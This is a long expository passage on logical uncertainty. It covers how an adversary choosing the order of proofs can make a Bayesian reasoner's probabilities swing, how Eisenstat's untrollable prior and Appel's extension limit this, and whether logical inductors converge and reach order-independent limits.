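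The other commenter replied that a Bayesian should give some probability to the hypothesis that an adversary is showing only the implications that suit them, and that this hypothesis would dominate over time. nostalgebraist answered that the problem doesn't require an adversary. Even if logical facts arrive "in a 'fair' way", a reasoner can be unlucky and meet a run of them that all push its beliefs in the same direction.

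This can be proved for the coin-tossing reasoner. Suppose it starts at 1/2 for x, and each day a fair coin decides whether it learns "if x, then s" or "if not x, then s", where s is a new sum. Each theorem is equally likely to halve or double the odds of x. After 100 theorems, there is a 37% chance that the reasoner is at least 99.9% sure of either x or "not x". The odds follow a symmetric random walk, so with probability 1 they will pass every level, however high or low, again and again.

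This assumes that the reasoner never learns the sums, since learning them would cancel the effect of the implications. If no more than three sums are unlearned at any one time, the odds of x stay within a factor of eight of their starting value. Neither Demski nor nostalgebraist offers evidence about how often real mathematics produces long one-sided runs.

### Good orders and weaker trolls

Demski hoped that a GLS-coherent reasoner might still converge under a broad class of proof orders. The example with sums suggests choosing an order that proves y before "if x, then y", or soon after. But if y is undecidable, it has no proof, and no program can tell in general which sentences are undecidable. The reasoner would have to either ignore "if x, then y" indefinitely or accept that updating on it will change the probability of x.

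He also hoped for a reasoner that no troll could beat without more computing power than the reasoner had. He thought this unlikely even then, and his argument about predictable trolls removes most of the hope, because a troll that merely lists proofs can push x down as far as it likes. To make x swing, the troll must also know when to change direction, but it doesn't need a fast computer for that. It can calculate the reasoner's probabilities slowly while it keeps pushing the same way, until it confirms that some earlier push went far enough. The extra pushes can't undo that effect, and the troll can then reverse direction as long as none of them has taken the probability to 0 or 1. More computing power therefore doesn't protect a reasoner who conditions on □t.

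Demski's later posts on the subject neither prove nor refute the hope for a broad class of good orders. *An Untrollable Mathematician* instead addresses a question the provability theorems left open, whether conditioning on some other side information would help, and reports that Eisenstat found a prior for which it does.

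## Is there a Bayesian prior that no proof order can troll?

Sam Eisenstat found a Bayesian prior that no proof order can troll, and Demski published it in January 2018 in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. A program can calculate the prior's probabilities, and a reasoner who uses it conditions on each new theorem as a Bayesian should. Whatever order the theorems arrive in, the probability of each unsettled sentence stays between a fixed floor and ceiling, and it always converges. The drawback of this protection is that the reasoner learns very little from the theorems it sees.

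### Drawing sentences at random

Let μ be a computable distribution that gives every sentence a positive probability. We draw sentences at random from μ, one at a time, forever, and discard any that contradicts the ones already kept. The test for contradiction uses only Boolean algebra. After "A and B", for example, it rejects "not A". It would still accept "not A" after B alone, even if some long proof in PA shows that B implies A. The test needs only truth tables, though these grow exponentially with the number of distinct parts that Boolean algebra can't break down.

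The prior probability of a sentence s is the chance that s turns up somewhere in the sequence. Either s or "not s" is almost certain to turn up eventually, so the whole sequence almost certainly settles whether each sentence is true or false. If s has a weight of 0.01 and "not s" has a weight of 0.005, for example, the test allows at least one of them at every step, so the chance of drawing one of them is at least 0.005 each time. The chance that neither has appeared after 1,000 steps is below 0.7%.

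So far this is an older construction of Demski's with a weaker consistency test. Eisenstat's idea was to treat the sequence as the list of sentences that the reasoner will be told, in that order. When the nth sentence to arrive is "if x, then t", the reasoner conditions on the event "announcement number n is 'if x, then t'". If s is still possible after the announcements so far, the chance that it comes next is

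μ(s) / (total weight of all sentences still possible).

The reasoner in *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* treats the sentences announced to it as random draws, but the guarantees hold even if a troll picks every one. The announcements only have to avoid contradicting each other by Boolean algebra, which is always true of theorems of a consistent theory.

### The same beliefs with a different update

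Conditioning on the announcement of each theorem, rather than on its truth, is all that protects Eisenstat's prior from trolling. Without the announcements, the prior is computable to any accuracy, obeys the Boolean laws and gives every theorem a positive probability, so the trolling theorem in *All mathematicians are trollable* applies to anyone who starts with these probabilities and conditions on the truth of each theorem.

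The odds-halving trick works because "if x, then t" is certain to be true if x is false. But even if x is false, this sentence is not certain to be announcement number n, so the formula that multiplies the odds of x by P(t given x) no longer applies.

For example, suppose that x, "not x", t₁ and "not t₁" each have weight 0.1. The sentences t₂ and "not t₂" have weight 0.05 each, t₃ and "not t₃" have 0.025 each, and so on. Other sentences have either negligible weight or no bearing on these. All the t's are theorems, but the reasoner doesn't know that.

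The troll announces "if x, then t₁". The sentences x, "not x", t₁ and "not t₁" now matter to x, and each is equally likely to come first. If x comes first, x is true. If "not x" or "not t₁" comes first, x is false. If t₁ comes first, x and "not x" are still equally likely. The probability of x is therefore 1/4 + 1/8, or 0.375. Conditioning on the truth of the same theorem would give x a probability of 1/3.

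| Theorems "if x, then t" shown | Probability of x, conditioning on truth | Probability of x, conditioning on the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.321 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.297 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.275 |

In the last column, the probability never falls below 0.274, however many of these theorems the troll announces. Each theorem adds another sentence, such as "not t₁" or "not t₂", that would refute x if drawn before it. But the later t's have so little weight that they are unlikely to be drawn before x.

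### A floor and a ceiling

The general bound takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose that the announcements so far imply neither s nor "not s" by Boolean algebra. Then s could come next. Its chance of doing so is μ(s) divided by a total weight of at most 1, so it is at least μ(s). The probability that s turns up at some point can't be lower than the probability that it turns up next, so

P(s) ≥ μ(s).

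The same argument gives P(not s) ≥ μ(not s). Since exactly one of the two eventually turns up, P(s) ≤ 1 − μ(not s).

If μ(s) = 0.01 and μ(not s) = 0.005, the probability of s therefore stays between 0.01 and 0.995 under every proof order, until the announcements settle s and its probability becomes 0 or 1. The logical induction criterion does not guarantee such bounds on any particular day.

### Why the probabilities converge

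With only a floor and a ceiling, a probability could still swing between 0.01 and 0.995 forever. If the announcements eventually settle x, its probability stops moving. The difficult case is an undecidable x, which the theorems of PA never settle.

The usual Bayesian convergence argument doesn't work here because the prior assigns probability 1 to x or "not x" turning up, and so assigns probability zero to what actually happens when a process announces only theorems. Demski's proof instead shows that new theorems gradually lose their influence on the probability of x. The version here uses a cleaner argument for one of the proof's two steps, taken from a comment on his post.

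Suppose μ(x) = 0.01. Choose a finite set F of sentences that includes x and is large enough to leave a total weight of only 0.0001 outside it. Now imagine the draws continuing from today, and count every draw, including those the test rejects. The chance of drawing x before anything outside F is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0001), or about 99%.

Drawing x settles whether x is true. If the test accepts x, then x is true, and if the test rejects x, the sentences already kept must have refuted it. So there is a 99% chance that draws from F alone settle x.

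The other step limits the troll's influence on those draws. If F has m sentences, there are at most 2ᵐ ways to mark them true or false. Each announcement may permanently rule out some of these combinations. Since there are finitely many, the announcements rule out no more after some step N. The test's treatment of sequences of draws from F depends only on which combinations survive, so it stays the same from then on, whatever else the troll announces.

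New theorems can now affect x only in the 1% of cases where a draw from outside F comes first. When the troll announces "if y, then x" for some y outside F, the announcement matters only if y is drawn before x, which is unlikely. So from step N onwards, the probability of x stays within a band about one percentage point wide. A larger F gives a narrower band, so the probability converges.

The proof also shows that the limit doesn't depend on the order. The set of sentences announced alone determines which combinations survive in the end. Two processes that announce the same theorems in different orders may reach step N at very different times, but they leave the same combinations, so their probabilities for x end up in the same narrow band. Since the band can be as narrow as we like, the two limits are equal, even for undecidable sentences. The convergence theorem for logical inductors doesn't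 establish that their limits are independent of the order.

If the process eventually announces every theorem of PA, the limit is coherent with PA, because each theorem gets probability 1 when it is announced and keeps it. No program can therefore calculate a suitable N for every sentence and every margin, because such a program could also calculate the limit, and no computable assignment is coherent with PA. A reasoner with Eisenstat's prior therefore knows that its beliefs will settle, but has no general way to tell when.

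### Almost every sentence can still swing

The main objection comes from a comment on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*. The weights add up to 1, so fewer than 100 sentences can have a weight above 0.01. For all the others the floor is at most 0.01, and for most it is far lower. The commenter called this trollability in a weaker sense, because only finitely many sentences can be protected against swings from ε to 1 − ε.

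A low floor doesn't prove that a troll can reach it, but the example above shows that the danger is real. Suppose the t's stay the same but the weights of x and "not x" fall from 0.1 to one millionth each. Ten implications now bring the probability of x down to about 0.0005, half the figure for a reasoner who conditions on truth. The draws will almost certainly settle all ten t's before x or "not x" comes up. In the reasoner's view, x remains possible only if all ten are true, which has a chance of 1 in 1,024, and even then x is no more likely than "not x".

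The troll can then push the probability of x back up. It first announces the ten t's themselves, which makes the implications redundant and returns the probability to 0.5. It then announces ten theorems of the form "if c, then x", where the c's are refutable and have the same weights as the t's had. This raises the probability of x to about 0.9995.

This works on all but finitely many sealed units. Let T be a theorem that the reasoner considers at most 0.1% likely, such as a long conjunction of theorems it doubts. Any one sentence mentions only finitely many units, so for all but finitely many units x, the sentences that mention x have a tiny total weight. The draws will therefore almost certainly settle T before a drawn sentence mentions x. Once the troll announces "if x, then T", the probability of x is at most slightly above 0.1%. For any one sentence, though, the troll eventually runs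 out of theorems with enough weight to repeat the trick, as the convergence proof requires.

(The commenter's claim about "all but finitely many sentences" is slightly too strong. "Not not s" always has the same probability as s, and so do infinitely many other sentences equivalent to s by Boolean algebra. These all share its protection.)

A reasoner could give extra weight to the sentences it cares about most, but it has a limited amount of weight to give. To use this bound to guarantee that a sentence's probability stays between 5% and 95%, the reasoner must give a weight of 0.05 to the sentence and another 0.05 to its negation, so it can protect fewer than ten unrelated sentences. The commenter also found it unnatural to protect only finitely many members of an infinite family whose members seem essentially alike. An example is the family of claims that a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2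 on input 1, on input 2, and so on. A troll could move the reasoner's probabilities for nearly all of these claims almost at will.

Another reader concluded that the beliefs were "essentially arbitrary" between the floor and the ceiling, and so were uninformative about any sentence that was still open. The reply was that the reasoner still follows a probability distribution over worlds that respect the Boolean connectives, and that its probabilities converge. That answers the charge of arbitrariness, since the theorems announced so far fix the probability of every sentence, but the objection about swings remains. Someone who has to bet on x before step N may be 99.95% sure of it only because of which theorems the troll has shown.

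### A reasoner that never notices the troll

Readers of the illustrated version also heard that the prior avoids trolling in a way that is "a bit cheaty". The reasoner expects the next announcement to come from the same random draws as before, however many it has already seen. A reply compared the reasoner to someone who sees only blue blocks come out of a collection and still thinks the next block is as likely to be red as before.

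Under the formula for the next announcement, each announcement can exclude some sentences, but it rescales the chances of all the others by the same factor. If one sentence was initially twice as likely as another to come next, it is still twice as likely after a billion announcements, unless the test has excluded one of them. A troll could therefore announce only sentences of the form "if x, then …" for years without the reasoner ever suspecting a pattern.

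The reasoner also doesn't learn from the fact that a sentence has stayed unsettled. If x and "not x" have a combined weight of 0.015, the prior assigns a probability below 10⁻⁶⁵ to 10,000 announcements leaving x unsettled. An undecidable x does stay unsettled through all of them, yet the reasoner still gives at least a 1.5% chance that the next announcement will be x or "not x".

The prior is safe from the troll partly because it isn't designed to predict anything. As a result, it learns patterns poorly, which is one of the drawbacks Demski foresaw in *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*.

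A logical inductor does much better here. Suppose we treat each claim that the slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on a given input as a unit, ignoring its internal structure. Suppose also that μ is symmetrical, so that swapping a unit with its negation throughout a sentence leaves the sentence's weight unchanged. Then any unit that the announcements haven't mentioned has a probability of exactly 1/2, so the reasoner still gives the next claim 1/2 after a million confirmed outputs. A logical inductor's price for the nth claim approaches $1 as n grows, even if each run takes far longer than the inductor can wait.

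Someone could build a pattern into μ by giving a lot of weight to sentences like "if the claim holds for input 7, it holds for input 8". But they would have to choose the patterns before seeing any theorems, while the guarantee for logical inductors covers every list of theorems that an efficient program can produce. Demski presented Eisenstat's prior as progress, but still called logical induction the "gold standard for logical uncertainty" at the end of the illustrated version.

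Adding better hypotheses about the source of the theorems could help, but Demski's result about honest speakers means no computable version of the prior can include all such hypotheses.

### Learning rules beyond Boolean algebra

Nine days after Demski's post, Appel (2018) sketched a richer version of Eisenstat's prior in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*. Eisenstat's prior applies one fixed rule, Boolean consistency, to the sequence. Appel wanted the reasoner to learn other rules from the theorems it sees. For example, if a program M has so far printed only true sentences, the reasoner might learn to reject any sequence that contains both "M prints φ" and "not φ".

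An earlier prior of Demski's had pursued the same aim by drawing programs that list infinitely many sentences, such as the axioms of PA. The trouble is that nobody can say how long to wait before concluding that φ isn't on such a list. With Eisenstat's prior, by contrast, there is a known number of draws after which φ or "not φ" has almost certainly appeared, and a program can therefore calculate the probabilities. To keep this property, Appel replaced the lists with checks that must finish within a time limit. Each check is a program that takes a sequence of sentences and accepts or rejects it. The process then repeats four steps:

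1. Draw a check at random, and add it to a pool if it keeps to the time limit and accepts the sequence so far.
2. Draw a sentence φ, with φ and "not φ" equally likely.
3. Run every check in the pool on both possible continuations. Discard any check that runs out of time or rejects both.
4. Compare the total weight of the checks that accept only φ with that of the checks that accept only "not φ". Choose between the two sentences with probabilities in proportion to these weights, and discard the checks on the losing side.

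Boolean consistency is now one of many possible checks. Appel argues that the true rules eventually outweigh the checks that disagree with them if the reasoner sees only theorems. No theorem eliminates a check that expresses a true rule. A check that disagrees with that rule about some theorem is eliminated when the theorem arrives, so the total weight of the checks that will disagree in future shrinks towards zero. Suppose the true rules about a sentence have a combined weight of 0.01. If the checks that disagree with them also weigh 0.01, the reasoner gives the right answer a probability of 1/2. Once the weight of those checks falls to 0.0001, the probability rises to about 99%.

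The weights matter because a fast search will always find some checks that fit the whole past but give different answers for the next sentence. Appel points out that a reasoner who chose between the two sides by tossing a fair coin would be wrong on half of such sentences forever.

Appel puts the main claims under the heading "Handwaving", and the design has known problems. A check that fails only in rare circumstances can survive for a long time, so the reasoner may expect some rules to hold for a long time and then fail. Appel also hoped to avoid the full Boolean test, which takes a lot of computation and leaves no room for uncertainty about large Boolean formulas that nobody has had time to work out. A rule that needs less computation would reject a sequence only when it contains "not φ" along with some sentences and an explicit statement that those sentences together imply φ. According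 to an update to the post, this rule can get stuck where it forbids both φ and "not φ", and the reasoner would then become nearly certain that the rule will fail one day. A possible fix is to let the process halt at such points and rescale the probabilities. Appel reported that a program could still approximate the rescaled probabilities, but postponed the proof.

The protection against trolls doesn't carry over automatically either. In Eisenstat's version, a sentence that is drawn joins the sequence whenever Boolean algebra allows it, and the floor of μ(s) depends on this. In Appel's version, "not s" can join instead if the checks against s have nearly all the weight, so the probability of s could fall far below μ(s) while s is still open. Some checks may also depend on the order of the sentences, which would undermine the proof that the limit is independent of that order. The post gives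 no new floor and no new proof of order-independence. Undecidable sentences also remain a difficulty, because a process that is sure to produce φ or "not φ" within a known time can't express the belief that neither will appear for an astronomically long time.

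## Can a proof order stop a logical inductor from converging?

No order of theorems can stop a logical inductor's prices from converging. The convergence theorem covers every consistent deductive process, including a troll who announces theorems. The odds-halving trick can keep a Bayesian's probabilities swinging forever, but some step of the trick must fail against a logical inductor.

### The same trick against a market

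Suppose LIA prices x at 80 cents. The troll needs a theorem t for which "x and t" costs at most half as much as x. It can easily find one, because on any day LIA prices all but finitely many sentences at zero. Say it picks one where "x and t" costs 40 cents, and announces "if x, then t".

From then on, x and "x and t" have the same truth value in every plausible world. A trader can sell a share of x for 80 cents, buy a share of "x and t" for 40, and keep the difference at no risk. Such trades push the two prices together but don't determine where they meet. Conditioning sets both at 0.4/0.6, or about 67 cents. In a market, x could also stay at 80 cents while "x and t" rises to match it, which would be better here because t is true whether or not x is.

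The value the prices converge to depends on which traders have money. Some programs on TradingFirm's list bet exactly as a conditioning reasoner would, and early on they may have enough influence to push the price of x below 40 cents after a series of theorems that begin "if x". The troll can then switch to theorems of the form "if c, then x", where c is refutable, and the same programs may push the price above 60 cents.

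These followers lose money on each round trip. A follower that sells a share at 40 cents and buys it back at 60 loses 20 cents to a trader that buys low and sells high. A budget of $3 covers at most 15 such round trips. After that, the follower has no influence on the price, whatever the troll announces. A Bayesian reasoner has nothing like a budget, so it reacts to the thousandth "if x" theorem by the same formula as the first.

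A troll also can't drive the price of an undecidable sentence x to zero by listing "if x, then y" for every theorem y, though this would work on a Bayesian's odds. Non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price of x above zero.

A logical inductor may also learn to expect the troll's theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if you condition a logical inductor on x, by dividing its price for "x and s" by its price for x for each sentence s, the resulting prices form a logical inductor over the theory with x added. So if x is not refutable and an efficient program can list the troll's theorems t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, the conditional price of tₙ on day n approaches $1. The sums that kept halving the coin-tossing reasoner's odds would eventually cause almost no surprise. But a troll with a slow enough search can still find surprising theorems every day, so this alone wouldn't ensure convergence.

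### The case for giving up strict conditioning

A logical inductor avoids the trick because it doesn't always update by conditioning, as a Bayesian is supposed to. Demski defends this in *Radical Probabilism*, named after a view developed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Jeffrey treated probabilities as degrees of personal belief, but denied that a rational person must always revise them by conditioning.

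The standard argument for conditioning is another Dutch book. If a bookie knows that you will revise your beliefs by a different rule, they can arrange bets before and after the revision so that you lose whatever happens. Demski objects that the bookie must know how you will revise your beliefs. Any bookie who knows something you don't can beat you, so the argument applies only to people who also know in advance how they will respond to the evidence. It doesn't cover someone halfway through a long calculation, who doesn't know what they will believe when it ends.

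Jeffrey's view drops three assumptions: that whatever you learn becomes certain, that your probabilities conditional on it stay the same when you learn it, and that only observations can change your mind. A single revision can then be almost anything, but the whole sequence of revisions is still constrained. One constraint is that beliefs must eventually settle, because otherwise a bookie could exploit them by repeatedly buying low and selling high, as the trader does.

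A reader asked Demski which bookies count. In a traditional Dutch book, the bookie is certain to profit, but the bookie in this argument could be left with a losing bet if your belief fell and never recovered. Demski agreed that the argument fails by the traditional standard, and pointed to a different proof of convergence by the statistician Sandy Zabell. The logical induction criterion doesn't require certain profit, because it allows a trader to end up with one losing share.

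A more technical objection is that almost any change in probabilities can be described as conditioning on some invented piece of evidence, so perhaps a logical inductor is a Bayesian after all and the trolling theorem applies to it. Demski accepts the description but points out that the evidence can only be worked out after the change. MarketMaker first searches for prices at which the traders' orders balance, and there may be several such sets of prices. The troll's trick only works if the probabilities before the announcement already fix the reaction to "if x, then t".

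Giving up conditioning has a cost that matters for proof order. Jeffrey proposed a rule for evidence that makes a sentence A more likely without making it certain. If the evidence moves A to probability c, then for any other sentence B

new P(B) = c × P(B given A) + (1 − c) × P(B given not A).

Suppose A and B each have probability 0.5, and there is a 0.4 chance that both are true. Moving B to 0.6 raises A to 0.56, and then moving A to 0.6 raises B to about 0.62. In the opposite order, B ends at 0.6 and A at about 0.62. Ordinary conditioning on two facts gives the same result in either order. Jeffrey regarded the dependence on order as a flaw and preferred to describe uncertain evidence by how much it multiplies the odds, because multiplication gives the same answer in any order.

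LIA has no such repair. In the market with one bull and one bear, the bull ended up rich when the proof arrived on day 2, but the same proof on day 3 left both traders unable to trade. The order and timing of proofs affect how much money each trader has, and therefore later prices.

### A troll that watches the prices

A troll could also read the market prices every evening and use them to choose the next morning's theorem. For example, it could announce "if x" theorems until the price of x falls below 40 cents, then "if c, then x" theorems until the price rises above 60, and then start again. This seems to go beyond the convergence theorem, because a deductive process is a fixed sequence of sets and does not react to anything.

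If the troll is a program, however, the troll and LIA together produce a fixed sequence of sets. The troll chooses D₁, and LIA calculates the prices for day 1 from it. The troll uses those prices to choose D₂, and the two continue in turn. Each step is a finite calculation, so a single program that contains both the troll and LIA can work out Dₙ for any n. That program is a deductive process. If we run LIA on it, we get exactly the prices from the contest, because LIA's prices on day n depend only on the sets up to Dₙ. The theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues covers every deductive process, so the prices converge.

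This argument requires a method that can set prices day by day as theorems arrive, as LIA can. By itself, the logical induction criterion only compares a complete sequence of prices with a complete sequence of theorems.

A logical inductor's prices converge no matter how much computing power the troll has. Before each announcement, the troll could simulate LIA for a million days under every theorem it might choose, then pick the one that leads to the largest swing. The prices would still converge, because the definition of a deductive process sets no time limit and the trader that buys low and sells high uses only the prices. By comparison, Demski once hoped for a Bayesian reasoner that would be safe from trolls with less computing power than itself.

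The troll's plan must therefore stall eventually. For example, the price of x might settle at 45 cents while the troll is still waiting for it to fall below 40. If the troll keeps announcing only "if x" theorems, it may never announce the other theorems of arithmetic, and the limit may then not be coherent with PA, unless the troll also works through a standard list of theorems.

### Coin tosses and lies

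The theorem covers only computable processes. A troll that tosses a coin to choose between two theorems each day will almost certainly produce a sequence that no program could reproduce.

LIA can still run against this troll, because each day's calculation needs only the finite sets announced so far. The proof that no efficient trader exploits LIA also carries over, because MarketMaker's guarantee doesn't depend on the theorems, Budgeter only has to look up the sets that have arrived, and TradingFirm's weights stay the same. The prices therefore converge. This follows from the construction but goes beyond the theorem as stated.

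Some other guarantees don't carry over so easily. The prices now depend on the coin tosses, so no program can compute them without being given the tosses, and they aren't a market as Garrabrant and colleagues define it. Their theorems on a logical inductor's beliefs about its own prices refer to those prices through the program that computes them. Without such a program, the theorems would need new proofs, if they hold at all.

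Contradictory announcements do more damage. If the troll announces φ and later "not φ", no plausible worlds remain, so any prices satisfy the criterion. LIA's safeguards also fail, because Budgeter scales each trade according to the plausible worlds and has none left to check. If it then let every trade through, the troll's followers could lose money without limit, and their losses could pay for endless price swings.

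A lie that never leads to an open contradiction doesn't prevent convergence. Suppose the troll announces "1+1=3" and never announces anything that conflicts with it by Boolean algebra. Some worlds then stay plausible forever and the prices converge, but the price of "1+1=3" goes to $1 even though the statement is false.

### How many swings can LIA make?

For LIA, we can also bound the number of swings. We derived the bound below from the constants in the proof by Garrabrant and colleagues, but it is not one of their theorems. It assumes that at least one world stays plausible every day.

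Count one swing whenever the price of x goes from 40 cents or less to 60 cents or more. LIA keeps the gain of trader k with budget b below 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. If that trader gains at least g dollars on every swing, then

number of swings < 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ / g.

The trader from the convergence proof starts buying at just under 45 cents and selling at just over 55, so it is guaranteed only 10 cents per swing. A trader with steeper signals, which buys only below 40.01 cents and sells only above 59.99, gains at least 19.98 cents per swing. It still scales its trades proportionally within the last hundredth of a cent, which keeps its strategy continuous. It never holds more than one share and always risks less than $1, so with a budget of $1, Budgeter doesn't change its trades.

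If this trader is number 19 on the list, k + b is 20. It can gain at most $3,145,728, so there can be at most about 15.7 million swings. The gentler trader in the same place would give a bound of about 31.5 million. Trader 19 doesn't start until day 19, but this adds fewer than 20 swings. The bound is the same for every proof order, including one chosen by a troll that watches the prices.

The trader's place on the list makes an enormous difference.

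| Trader's place on the list | Most it can gain with a budget of $1 | Most swings between 40 and 60 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12 | 60 |
| 5 | $192 | about 960 |
| 10 | $6,144 | about 31,000 |
| 19 | $3,145,728 | about 15.7 million |
| 50 | about $6.8 × 10¹⁵ | about 3.4 × 10¹⁶ |

An ordinary list would put the program much later than nineteenth. If the list orders programs by length, a program of 100 bits comes after roughly 10³⁰ others, and the bound has more than 10²⁹ digits.

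But LIA works with any computable list that includes every efficient trader. Someone who cares about x can put its swing trader first, which limits x to 60 swings of this size under any proof order. That moves every other trader down one place and doubles their bounds. Eisenstat's prior is similarly limited, because it can strongly protect only a few chosen sentences.

These figures are ceilings. They don't show that a troll could force anything like 15.7 million swings.

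### Why the bound doesn't protect any particular day

The bound limits how many swings there are, but not when they happen. Even if x can swing only 60 times, the troll might cause 30 of them in the first year and start the next one a billion days later. Someone who checks the price that day could find it at 40 cents before a rise to 60, or at 60 before another fall.

No program can calculate in general when a theorem's price will have settled near $1. This can be true even when the number of swings has a known limit. For example, the crude reasoner that waits for proofs changes each probability at most once, but no program can calculate, for every theorem, a day by which that change will have happened.

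Each sentence also has its own bound on swings. After a troll has used up its swings on x, it can move on to another sentence, whose trader may be further down the list. So every sentence's price can converge even if, on every day, some sentence's price is in the middle of a large swing.

Garrabrant and colleagues' "no expected net update" theorem restricts trolls that move through many sentences on a timetable. If the theory can describe computations, the theorem applies to any list of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that an efficient program can produce. As n grows, the price of φₙ on day n approaches the inductor's expectation, on that day, of the price of φₙ on a suitable later day, such as day 2n.

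Suppose a troll plans to move the price of φₙ to 10 cents on day 2n and to 90 cents on day 3n, for every n. If the price always reached 90 cents on day 3n, the pattern would be simple enough for the inductor to learn. By day 2n it would predict a price close to 90 cents on day 3n, so the price on day 2n would already be close to 90 cents. The troll therefore can't carry out both parts of the plan for all large n.

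The theorem doesn't rule out swings whose dates or directions are too hard for efficient traders to predict. It also concerns what happens as n grows, so it gives no guarantee for a particular sentence on a particular day.

### Troll Bridge

Logical inductors also appear in a decision problem called Troll Bridge, where the troll does not manipulate the order of proofs. In the *Passing Troll Bridge* version, an agent can stay where it is for a payoff of 0.5 or try to cross a bridge for a payoff of 1. The agent sometimes acts purely to explore. If it crosses for that reason, the troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is 0.

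For an agent that chooses by proving things about its actions, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses when its logic is inconsistent, rather than when it is exploring. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It would then cross only if its logic were inconsistent, and in that case the bridge would explode. By Löb's theorem, this circular argument yields an actual proof that crossing leads to an explosion, so the agent doesn't cross. *Troll Bridge* compares this to a decision problem in which a medical condition makes people more likely to smoke and also causes cancer. In both cases, the agent avoids an action because of what it would reveal about the agent.

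Demski suggested that a similar argument would make an agent based on logical induction converge to not crossing. *Passing Troll Bridge* describes the argument as sketchy and reports a discussion suggesting that such an agent might be able to cross. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski calls the problem "real and concerning" but sees possible ways out.

This troll responds to the agent's reason for crossing and never chooses which theorems the agent sees. The circular argument is just as valid if the theorems arrive in the most helpful order. Convergence doesn't solve the problem either, because an agent's beliefs can converge to the conclusion that it should stay off the bridge.

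## Do different proof orders lead to the same final beliefs?

In the limit, every logical inductor over PA gives theorems probability 1 and refutable sentences probability 0, whatever order a complete deductive process uses. But two logical inductors can settle on 30% and 70% for the same undecidable sentence, even if they are given the same theorems on the same days. Changing only the order can cause such a difference for one close relative of LIA but not for another. Nobody seems to have published a proof either way for LIA itself.

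### How much freedom the criterion leaves

The limit must be coherent and non-dogmatic, so an undecidable sentence ends up with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The complexity bound that Garrabrant and colleagues prove, C × 2^(−κ(φ)), keeps the limit at least that far from both 0 and 1. If C is 1/10 and the shortest program that prints φ is 20 bits long, the limit can be anywhere from about one ten-millionth to one ten-millionth below 1. Because a different inductor may have a much smaller C, the bounds don't rule out any particular probability strictly between 0 and 1 for any one undecidable sentence.

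Uniform non-dogmatism restricts a logical inductor's final beliefs about infinite families of sentences. Suppose we add new symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … to the language, each of which can be true or false, and PA has no axioms about them. A reasoner might treat them as tosses of a fair coin and give "b₁ to bₙ are all true" a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. No logical inductor can end up with those beliefs, because a program can list these sentences and they are consistent together, so their limiting probabilities must all stay above some fixed positive number.

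The logical induction criterion doesn't determine the final price of "PA is consistent." For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's price on day n for "no proof of f(n) symbols or fewer derives a contradiction from PA" approaches $1. But the general claim that PA is consistent is undecidable, so its price settles somewhere below $1.

### Choosing the final price in advance

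A small change to LIA can make the price of an undecidable sentence x settle on any chosen fraction between 0 and 1. For example, the price settles on 30 cents if TradingFirm includes one more trader, at full weight, that orders 0.3 − p shares of x each day, where p is that day's price in dollars. This trader buys when the price is below 30 cents and sells when it is above.

This trader's gain on any day depends on whether x is true. But if we weight the two cases by 0.3 and 0.7, the average gain is always

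0.3 × (0.3 − p)(1 − p) − 0.7 × (0.3 − p)p = (0.3 − p)².

MarketMaker keeps the whole firm's gain below $1, and the ordinary traders cost the firm at most $2. The new trader can therefore never be more than $3 ahead, whether x is true or false. So the sum of (0.3 − p)² over all days is at most 3, and the price p must approach 30 cents. On any day when the price is at least 10 cents away from the target, the square is at least 0.01, so there can be at most 300 such days.

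The average gain is never negative, which limits the trader's losses too. The trader can lose at most $7 if x is true and about $1.29 if x is false. Because the firm's losses still have a limit, the rest of the existence proof works as before, and the new market is a logical inductor.

If the deductive process decided x, an unrestricted trader of this kind could lose money forever. A budget of $8 prevents this. It has no effect while x is undecided, because the trader never loses more than $7 in that case. With that budget, the modified algorithm works for every deductive process, and any proof order that leaves x undecided leads to a final price of exactly 30 cents for x.

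The method also works for several sentences at once, with a target for each combination of truth values that the theory allows. So for any coherent distribution, any finite list of sentences and any margin of error, some logical inductor's limit matches the distribution on that list to within that margin. In this sense, the limits of logical inductors are *dense* among the coherent distributions.

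This doesn't mean that every coherent distribution is a limit. A comment on *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* points out that there are only countably many logical inductors, since each needs a program, but uncountably many coherent distributions. Some of these distributions are also far from every limit if we compare more than finite lists of sentences. For example, a distribution might put all its probability on one world so complicated that no program could guess its truth values, even if it could revise each guess finitely many times. Every logical inductor's limit gives that world probability zero, because otherwise some finite list of facts would make the world more than 50% likely, and the inductor's daily prices would supply the guesses.

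### When one late theorem changes the limit

Proof order can affect the limit through LIA's budgets. To show this, suppose the extra trader has a budget of $8 and buys 20 shares of a theorem s on day 2, whatever the price. From day 3 it orders 0.3 − p shares of x, as before. We then compare two complete processes that differ only in when they list s.

If s arrives on day 2, the trader's shares of s can't lose money in any plausible world. Budgeter lets the trader continue, and the price of x goes to 30 cents.

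If s arrives on day 3, buying s on day 2 is risky. The price of s that day must be at least 40 cents, because at any lower price the trader could afford all 20 shares and would gain more than $12 if s were true, but it can never be more than $3 ahead. At 40 cents or more, the 20 shares would cost at least $8, and they are worthless in some worlds plausible on day 2. Budgeter therefore stops the trader permanently on day 3, before it has traded any x, so the other traders alone determine where the price of x settles.

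That final price would be the same whether the trader's target was 30 or 70 cents, because the trader never uses its target. The price must be at least 20 cents away from at least one of these targets. For that target, delaying a single theorem by a day changes the final probability of x by at least 20 percentage points.

This proves that a logical inductor's limit can depend on proof order, but the inductor in the proof is LIA with an extra trader at an unusually high weight. Ordinary LIA's list of traders includes the same strategy at a much lower weight, along with many others whose budgets depend on when theorems arrive. The effects of these differences seem unlikely to always cancel out, but that argument is only heuristic, and whether LIA's own limit changes with proof order appears to be an open question.

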